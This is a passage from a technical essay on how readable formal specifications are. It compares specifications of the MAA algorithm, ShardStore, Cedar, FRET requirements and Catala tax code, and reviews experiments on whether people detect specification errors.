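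The last column compares each version with an ordinary C program of 182 lines, to which Garavel and Marsso added 31 lines for a missing feature. A BASIC implementation without that feature has 227 lines. (Garavel and Marsso's conclusion lists the last LNT version at 345 lines in total, which doesn't match the sizes of its two files.) The REC version is long because it defines even 32-bit multiplication from scratch and includes 203 tests.

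All eight specifications are longer than the C program, unlike most of the specifications in HACL∗ and SymCrypt. The MAA's designers built it from 32-bit machine operations and arbitrary constants, so there is no compact mathematics for a specification to use. The C program also had little optimisation for a specification to leave out.

The three LOTOS versions show the effect of executability best. Garavel and a colleague made the 1991 text executable in 1992 with as few changes as possible, and it grew from 438 lines to 704, including the C code. In 2017 Garavel and Marsso simplified it to 423 lines, fewer than the original. By then they knew the algorithm very well, and this knowledge apparently affected the length more than executability did.

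The function MUL1 illustrates the two styles. It multiplies two 32-bit numbers modulo 2³² − 1. If U and L are the upper and lower halves of the 64-bit product, the product equals 2³²U + L. Because 2³² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2³² − 1, the product leaves the same remainder as U + L. The 2017 LNT version therefore computes U and L, adds them, and adds any carry to the result. The 1991 LOTOS version gives equations relating U, L, their 32-bit sum, the carry and the result, but no method of solving them.

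A much shorter declarative definition, "the remainder when XY is divided by 2³² − 1", does not always match the algorithm. If X is 2³² − 1 and Y is 1, the remainder is 0, but the algorithm returns 2³² − 1. A looser condition, that the result must leave the same remainder as XY, would allow both answers, so two banks could follow the specification, compute different codes for the same message, and reject each other's payments.

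The 1991 equations, as Garavel and Marsso reprint them, also appear to contain a mistake. One equation requires U + L = S + C. S has 32 bits and C has one, so S + C can't exceed 2³². If X and Y are both 2³² − 3, then U + L is 2³² + 3 and the equation has no solution, although the algorithm returns 4. The mistake may have entered when the text was copied, but running a specification would reveal this kind of mistake.

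Garavel and Marsso list no errors in the three older specifications. The errors they do list, which they found by running the newer versions and checking the official test data, were elsewhere:

- One international standard gave the length of a test message as 86 blocks, but it has 84. A longer test repeated the message seven times, not six as the standard stated.
- Another standard named the wrong inputs for three test results.
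- The handwritten C that accompanied the executable versions put the message blocks in reverse order, and one of its functions computed the upper half of a product incorrectly.

The study is not a fair comparison of the two styles. Garavel and colleagues at the same institute wrote all five executable versions, and they favour LNT, which is part of their own toolset. The versions also differ in language, age and purpose. The three non-executable versions are not all strongly declarative, since Garavel and Marsso describe the VDM text as close to functional programming. The MAA has exactly one correct output for each input, so the freedom that declarative specifications can leave is of no use here. Nobody measured how well readers understood any of the eight versions.

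### ShardStore's 450 lines

ShardStore, the S3 storage component that its developers test but don't fully verify, has much shorter models. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* reports 450 lines of reference models for 44,048 lines of implementation, or about 1%.

The index of stored data, for example, is a complicated structure kept partly in memory and partly on disk, and background tasks merge and move its pieces. Its reference model is a hash table, a standard lookup table. A test generates a random sequence of operations, such as storing two values, reclaiming disk space, restarting and reading a value back, then applies each one to both the index and the model and compares the results. Reclaiming space and restarting do nothing in the model, so any change they make to the stored values is an error. The team runs tens of millions of these sequences before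 each release.

The 1% figure understates how much a reviewer needs to read. Some of the implementation, including request routing, had no model in 2021. The models also leave out disk errors, so the rules for these are in the tests. After a disk error, a read may return nothing, but it must never return the wrong data. Two declarative properties cover crashes and shutdowns:

- If the store has reported that a write is safely on disk, a crash must not lose it, unless a later write has replaced it.
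- After a normal shutdown, the store must report every write as safe.

Without the second property, a store that never reported a write as safe would pass. Anyone worried about losing data needs these rules more than the hash table. The test code has another 8,422 lines, although much of it presumably generates and runs the tests.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, says in a post about the project that specifications are often large and complex and need experts to write them. The ShardStore team first used specialised modelling languages, then switched to Rust so that the engineers who wrote the product could maintain the models. Two experts worked on the models and tests for nine months, and a third worked on them for three months. By 2021, engineers with no training in formal methods were the last to have edited 18% of the test code, and they had made almost all the changes to the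 models since the first version. Other tests use the models in place of real components, so the build breaks if somebody changes a component and forgets to update its model.

The checks stopped 16 faults before they reached customers, including two in the reference models. One model could reuse an identifier that other code assumed was unique. Two faults in 450 lines of model is a higher rate than 14 in 44,048 lines, but the numbers are too small to show much more than that short, simple models can be wrong.

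Comparing a program with a model works best when only one result is correct. A more abstract specification can include events outside the program's control. *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* gives an example in which a few lines of specification cover a message that may arrive once, arrive twice or cause an error. The essay also describes how engineers at MongoDB, a database company, generated about 5,000 tests from a specification. They chose a low-level, deterministic part of the program, so they could keep the specification fairly close to the code, but they still had to write their own tools.

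### Cedar's model and its production code

Cedar is a language for deciding who may do what in an application. A policy might permit the owner of a list to change it, or forbid interns from creating one. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe a Lean model of the language and a separate production version in Rust. They prove properties of the model, then use millions of random inputs to test whether the Rust code gives the same results.

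| Component | Lean model | Rust | Lean ÷ Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authoriser, which decide requests | 897 | 4,877 | 0.18 |
| Validator, which checks policies for type errors | 532 | 6,702 | 0.08 |
| Sets and maps | 244 | – | – |
| Parser, which reads the text of policies | – | 4,114 | – |
| Total | 1,673 | 15,693 | 0.11 |

The overall ratio is 0.14 if the parser, which has no model, is excluded. Speed explains most of the extra code in cryptographic libraries, but it can't fully explain it here, because the Lean authoriser was typically faster than the Rust one in the team's tests (6 microseconds against 10). Disselkoen and colleagues mention both optimisations and code that produces helpful error messages.

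The random tests found 21 bugs. Comparing the Rust code with the model revealed ten, and at least one of these was a mistake in the model, which rejected a valid way of writing an internet address. Testing short declarative properties directly on the Rust code revealed the other 11. For example, printing a policy and reading it back should give the same policy.

In one case, the model and the Rust code gave different lengths for the same piece of text because they counted different units. There are at least three reasonable choices. A flag emoji is one visible character, but it consists of two code points (the numbered units of the Unicode standard) and usually takes eight bytes. Nobody had discussed which unit to count. The team decided that the feature confused users and removed it.

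Attempts at proof found four more bugs, all in the validator. One made the validator run forever on inputs so unlikely that random testing had missed them. This supports Hayes and Jones's second objection, but the 21 bugs are a good reason to run the model as well.

The project still works this way. According to Lean's page on Cedar, the models are about ten times smaller than the production code. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) extends the Lean work to tools that analyse policies, for example by checking whether two sets of policies allow exactly the same requests. Modelling five of these tools and proving them correct took one working day, and three later additions to the language took four to eight days each. The service's developers use the resulting models for prototyping and testing, which shows that they can run the models but not that they could maintain the proofs.

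### Proving short properties of a model

Disselkoen and colleagues proved seven properties of the Lean model:

- If any "forbid" policy applies, Cedar denies the request.
- If no "permit" policy applies, Cedar denies the request.
- If Cedar allows a request, some "permit" policy applied.
- The order of the policies, and any duplicates, make no difference.
- Considering only the policies relevant to a request gives the same decision as considering all of them.
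- A policy that the validator accepts never causes a type error.
- Every function terminates.

These statements are easier to judge than the model. A reader of the model alone would have to work out from its code that the order of policies is irrelevant. The proofs also save reviewers from rechecking each property whenever the model changes.

However, the seven properties don't replace the model. The second and third are equivalent, because Cedar can only allow or deny a request. An authoriser that denied every request would also satisfy all seven, because none of them requires Cedar to allow a request when some "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. Torlak's formal definition includes this requirement by using "if and only if". A reader who starts from that definition can skip the authoriser but still has to know when a policy "applies", and most of the 897 lines in the table's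 first row probably deal with that.

The integer square root is simpler because its two conditions allow only one answer for each n ≥ 0. Once somebody has proved that the counting loop meets them, a reader can ignore the loop. In general, if the proved properties allow only one result, the model is an intermediate step like CompCert's intermediate languages. If they allow several, the reader has to consult the model to see which one it gives, or accept any of them.

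A model also protects a declarative specification from contradictions like those that AI agents found in Vero, because a working example shows that all the conditions can be met at once. Gabbay, Jakobsson and Sojakova (2021), in *Money grows on (proof-)trees*, specify a ledger for digital tokens mainly through declarative rules. One rule says that reading an owner's balance after setting it gives the new value, and another says that setting it changes nobody else's balance. They proved that three existing programs follow the specification, so its rules can't contradict one another. To check whether the rules were strong enough, they derived from them that reading a balance never changes the total supply of tokens. But the specification deliberately lets programs refuse requests for reasons it doesn't list, so a ledger that refused every transfer would still comply.

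Cedar's reviewers also depend on testing to connect the model to the Rust code, whereas the seL4 team proved the connection between its Haskell prototype and the C code. Cedar's proofs don't cover the parser. If it read "forbid" as "permit", every theorem about the model would still be true. The test that prints policies and reads them back would also pass if the printing code made the same swap, although the first handwritten policy would reveal the error.

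## Specification languages for readers who are not verification experts

Cedar's seven properties are easy to understand in English, but their formal versions are in Lean, which few people who write access policies can read. The person who knows what a program should do is often an engineer, a lawyer or a product manager with no training in formal logic. Several languages and tools are designed to present specifications in a form these people can judge for themselves.

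### Design choices that help a reader

Suppose a public library charges 20 pence for each day a book is late, and children pay nothing. Six design choices could make a formal version easier for a librarian to check:

| Design choice | In the library's specification | Mistake it helps to prevent or expose |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted vocabulary | Every deadline uses one of a few fixed phrases, such as "within 14 days" | One phrase with two meanings |
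| Explicit defaults and exceptions | "The fine is 20p a day", then "exception: members under 16 pay nothing" | Two rules that both apply, with no sign of which one wins |
| Units and types | "14 days", never just 14 | Comparing days with hours |
| Named domain concepts | "Overdue" instead of a comparison of two dates | Slightly different tests in different rules |
| No hidden imports | The definition of "overdue" appears beside the rules that use it | A definition that nobody opens |
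| Generated examples | "Due Friday, returned Monday: 60p" | Charging for days when the library is closed |

Familiar names can also mislead. A librarian who sees "overdue" already knows what it means at the front desk, and may not notice that the formal definition is different. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) summarises earlier experiments with computer scientists trained in Z, a formal specification language. When a specification referred to real-world things, the participants tended to use everyday reasoning about them instead of following the logic.

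### An engine requirement in FRET

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is a free program in which engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETISH. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes four projects that used it. Each FRETISH sentence has up to five fields in a fixed order: the operating mode in which it applies, a condition, the component responsible, the timing and the required response. Only the component and the response are compulsory. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) lists another optional field for probability.

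One of the projects concerned the software that controls a civilian jet engine. A requirement covered what happens under sensor faults while the engine is tracking the pilot's commands. In FRETISH it became:

- if ((sensorfaults) & (trackingPilotCommands)) Controller shall satisfy (controlObjectives)

This sentence has no timing field, and FRET then assumes "eventually". Let p stand for the two conditions holding together and r for the control objectives. The temporal-logic formula for the sentence amounts to:

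(p → F r) ∧ G((¬p ∧ X p) → X F r)

Here G means "at every moment from now on", F means "now or at some later moment", and X means "at the next moment". The part before ∧ covers a run in which p is true at the start, and the rest covers p becoming true later. In either case, r must be true at that moment or later. If a sensor fails at second 10 and recovers at second 20, a controller that first meets its objectives at second 300 satisfies the formula.

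Other timings give quite different requirements:

| Timing | What the controller must do once p becomes true |
|---|---|
| Omitted, or "eventually" | Meet the objectives at some moment, however late |
| "Immediately" | Meet them at that moment, but not necessarily afterwards |
| "Within 5 seconds" | Meet them at some moment in the next 5 seconds |
| "Always" | Meet them from then on, even after the sensor recovers |

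None of these means "for as long as both conditions last", which is probably the most natural reading of the English. FRET has since added "continual" conditions, which apply at every moment when they are true, so engineers can now express this meaning directly.

FRET draws a diagram of each requirement's timing, and *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) reports that it also has a simulator and explanations in words. An engineer who can't read the formula can therefore see that the response may come at any time. The engineer still has to decide whether that is acceptable, which may depend on a definition elsewhere. The name "controlObjectives" covers limits on several things, including how long the engine takes to settle, so its definition could contain a deadline that the requirement's wording doesn't show.

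The engine project started with 14 requirements in ordinary English and 20 test cases from Collins Aerospace, the industrial partner, and ended with 42 FRETISH requirements. The 28 additional ones came from studying the test cases and talking to experts, which suggests that the original text was short partly because it was incomplete. FRET stores them as "children" of the original 14, but *Plenty to FRET About* points out that this link is only for organisation. It does not establish that a system that meets all the children also meets the parent, so a reviewer who reads only the parents or only the children may miss something.

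A sentence can also be clear but too weak. Another project concerned a spacecraft with a robotic arm for grasping a spent rocket stage. One requirement was that the spacecraft's position must never equal the rocket stage's position. If each position is a single point, the two could collide without violating this requirement, because their centres would still be some distance apart.

### Tax law in Catala

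Statutes usually give a general rule and then list exceptions, sometimes many paragraphs later. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) introduces a programming language with the same structure. Programmers copy each paragraph of the statute into a file and write the matching code directly below it, so a lawyer can compare the two without searching.

Their main example is Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home. The general rule applies to people who owned the home and used it as their main residence for at least two of the last five years. A later paragraph limits the exemption to $250,000. Another raises the limit to $500,000 for a married couple who file a joint return, if they meet three conditions:

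- at least one spouse meets the ownership test;
- both spouses meet the residence test;
- neither spouse has used the exemption for another sale in the last two years.

In Catala, the higher limit is an "exception definition" that applies only under these conditions. If a couple meets them and makes a $400,000 profit, the exception replaces the ordinary limit and they owe no tax on it. Without the word "exception", both limits would apply, and the program would stop with an error instead of choosing one. The error exposes the missing priority, but only when somebody runs a case in which both limits apply.

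Exceptions can have their own exceptions. Catala's *Going modular with lists* describes an invented tax code in which people who earn more than $100,000 pay 30%, except those in overseas territories, who pay 25%. The test uses an income of $20,000, so neither rule applies. A reviewer would learn more from a test with two people who each earn $100,001, one of them overseas.

Catala has separate types for money, dates and lengths of time. In the 2021 version, lengths of time are always in days, so the Section 121 code has to express "2 years" as a number of days. A tax regulation defines a year as 365 days for this purpose, so the code requires 730 days. The code also keeps separate lists of the periods of ownership and of residence, because they don't have to overlap, which the statute leaves implicit.

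Lawyers were involved in Catala from the beginning. Its design follows the law professor Sarah Lawsky's analysis of how statutes work, and lawyers chose its keywords. Merigoux and colleagues expect a lawyer to work through the statute with a programmer and review the result, not to write Catala alone. In French government agencies, by contrast, lawyers typically write a detailed description in ordinary language, and programmers work from that, often without ever consulting the statute. According to interviews at one agency, programmers spent hours on the phone asking lawyers what the descriptions meant.

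Working in pairs is slow. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15% of Section 121, in roughly 350 lines including the text of the law.

Merigoux and colleagues also translated the rules for French family benefits, which come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. Their version agreed with the government's online simulator in every case they compared. But when they read the corresponding file in OpenFisca, the open-source project behind the simulator, they found that it wrongly applied an income cap to families with one child in overseas territories, who are exempt. OpenFisca's developers fixed the error.

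The Catala version has about 1,500 lines and the OpenFisca file has 365 lines of Python. The Catala figure includes the text of the law, and the Python file probably depends on others, so the fourfold difference doesn't measure how concise the languages are. Catala's designers accepted extra length to make checking easier, as did the people who wrote SymCrypt's specifications. The overseas exception would add length in any notation.

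There is little public evidence that anyone has relied on Catala for official calculations since 2025. OCaml's download page for version 1.1.0, *package catala*, describes the language as a research project with an unstable compiler. A record on code.gouv.fr, a French government site, shows that developers were still changing the code in March 2026.

### Reviewing code that an AI system wrote

People who ask an AI system for a program often have no specification except their original request. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates the resulting Python code into restricted English, mostly by fixed rules. A language model then compares this text with the request, highlights suspicious lines and asks the user about them. If the user changes a line, the tool changes the code to match.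 Once the user approves the text, automatic checks compare it with the code for all runs up to a fixed length.

Before designing the tool, Yuan and colleagues studied bugs in programs written by two AI models. Experienced programmers judged that a reader could recognise 156 of one model's 191 bugs, and 169 of the other's 203, from the English text alone. Most of the remaining bugs involved details of Python or its libraries. In nearly half the recognisable cases, the request had left something open and the AI model had made a plausible choice that the user might not want, such as dropping records the user expected to keep.

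In the evaluation, the share of programs that passed their tests on the first attempt rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the setup. Yuan and colleagues also report that study participants preferred the tool to its competitors. The improvement is large, but it combines the effects of the English text, the highlighted lines, the repairs and the automatic checks, so it doesn't show how often someone finds a mistake just by reading the text. Also, the programmers who judged most bugs to be recognisable could see the failing tests.

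The English text describes the code line by line, so users read a more familiar language but not much less text. The highlighting reduces how much they have to read, if the language model highlights the right lines.

The *claimcheck* tool applies a similar translation to specifications. In *New open tool*, fernanda explains that a language model translates a formal statement back into English without seeing the original requirement, and the tool checks this translation against the requirement. If the model could see the requirement, it might repeat what the author intended instead of reporting what the formal statement means.

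### What readers have to trust instead

A lawyer who reads Catala has to trust the compiler that turns it into a working program. The 2021 compiler had about 13,000 lines. Merigoux and colleagues used 3,500 lines of F∗ to prove that its most delicate step, which handles defaults and exceptions, is correct. But the proof doesn't cover every feature of the language, and the compiler uses its own version of the step instead of the proved code. That version is about 100 lines long, and the developers compared it with the proved one by eye.

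FRET's users depend on translation too. FRET can automatically translate requirements into inputs for a model checker or for NASA's Copilot language, but Farrell and colleagues had to translate them by hand to use Dafny. A mistake in the manual translation would make Dafny prove something other than the requirement, even if the FRETISH sentence and its diagram were correct.

Readers also have to trust the definitions behind named concepts. The ownership and residence tests in Section 121 both use a function that adds up periods from the last five years. If the function counted overlapping periods twice, a person whose single year of ownership appeared in two records would qualify for the exemption. The rule that uses the function would still appear to match the statute. Experts can check such a function once for all the rules that share it, but the lawyer needs to know that they have done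 so.

Simple languages also limit what people can express. FRET has no direct way to write "for every obstacle" or "some location". Farrell and colleagues had to replace such phrases with extra variables in seven of 28 requirements for an inspection rover. Catala deliberately excludes general recursion, which Merigoux and colleagues never needed for a statute.

*FlowCheck* (2026), a tool for people who build web applications with AI, limits its constraints to actions, screen elements and flows of information that a user can see. These constraints seem suitable for a rule such as "a private note never appears on the public page", but not for the formula that calculates interest on a loan. In return, users can write and read the constraints inside the application, and the tool checks them the same way whether a person or a language model wrote them.

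### Whether readers catch mistakes

Most support for these notations is opinion. In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), the industrial partner on the engine project called the FRETISH versions "much more clear" than the English ones. COHUBICOL's outside review, *Catala*, lists readability by non-experts among the claims made for the Catala language. For *SpecSyn* (2026), a tool that generates specifications of C code, programmers with some training rated 70 pairs of functions and specifications. They rated the tool's specifications about as highly as the reference ones, but they didn't have to find errors.

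Siu and colleagues looked for evidence in 25 papers that claimed people could interpret specifications written in temporal logic. None of the papers had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

They then ran an experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 sets of rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each set, they had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some permitted plan would lose, or no plan could follow the rules. On average they were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

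Each set of rules appeared as a formula, as indented English or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but they were not significantly more accurate with it. The length of the rules, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, also had no significant effect on accuracy. This is only weak evidence against the premise that a shorter text is easier to audit, because all the rules were short and there was a slight trend towards more errors in the complex ones.

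When the rules allowed the team to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. An auditor who imagines a sensible program and confirms that the specification permits it would make the same mistake and approve the sorting specification that accepts an empty list. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

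The experiment used an unfamiliar game and gave people little practice, so experienced engineers might do better with requirements from their own field. The English was also a direct translation of the formulas, without FRET's diagrams or simulator.

Merigoux and colleagues tried a more realistic task with 18 law students who had never programmed. After a short introduction, the students read part of the Section 121 code, in which the researchers had swapped a "≥" for a "≤" or the reverse. After 15 minutes of questions and answers, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but five of those seven had missed the error. Merigoux and colleagues call the result very encouraging for people with two hours' training. The students were French and didn't know US tax law, and no comparison group read the same rules in Python or in ordinary English.

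Siu and colleagues propose showing readers example plans alongside the rules, and asking them to choose among several specifications instead of approving one. For the engine requirement, a tool could show an engineer a run in which the controller ignores its objectives for five minutes and ask whether that is acceptable. The engineer could answer without knowing temporal logic.
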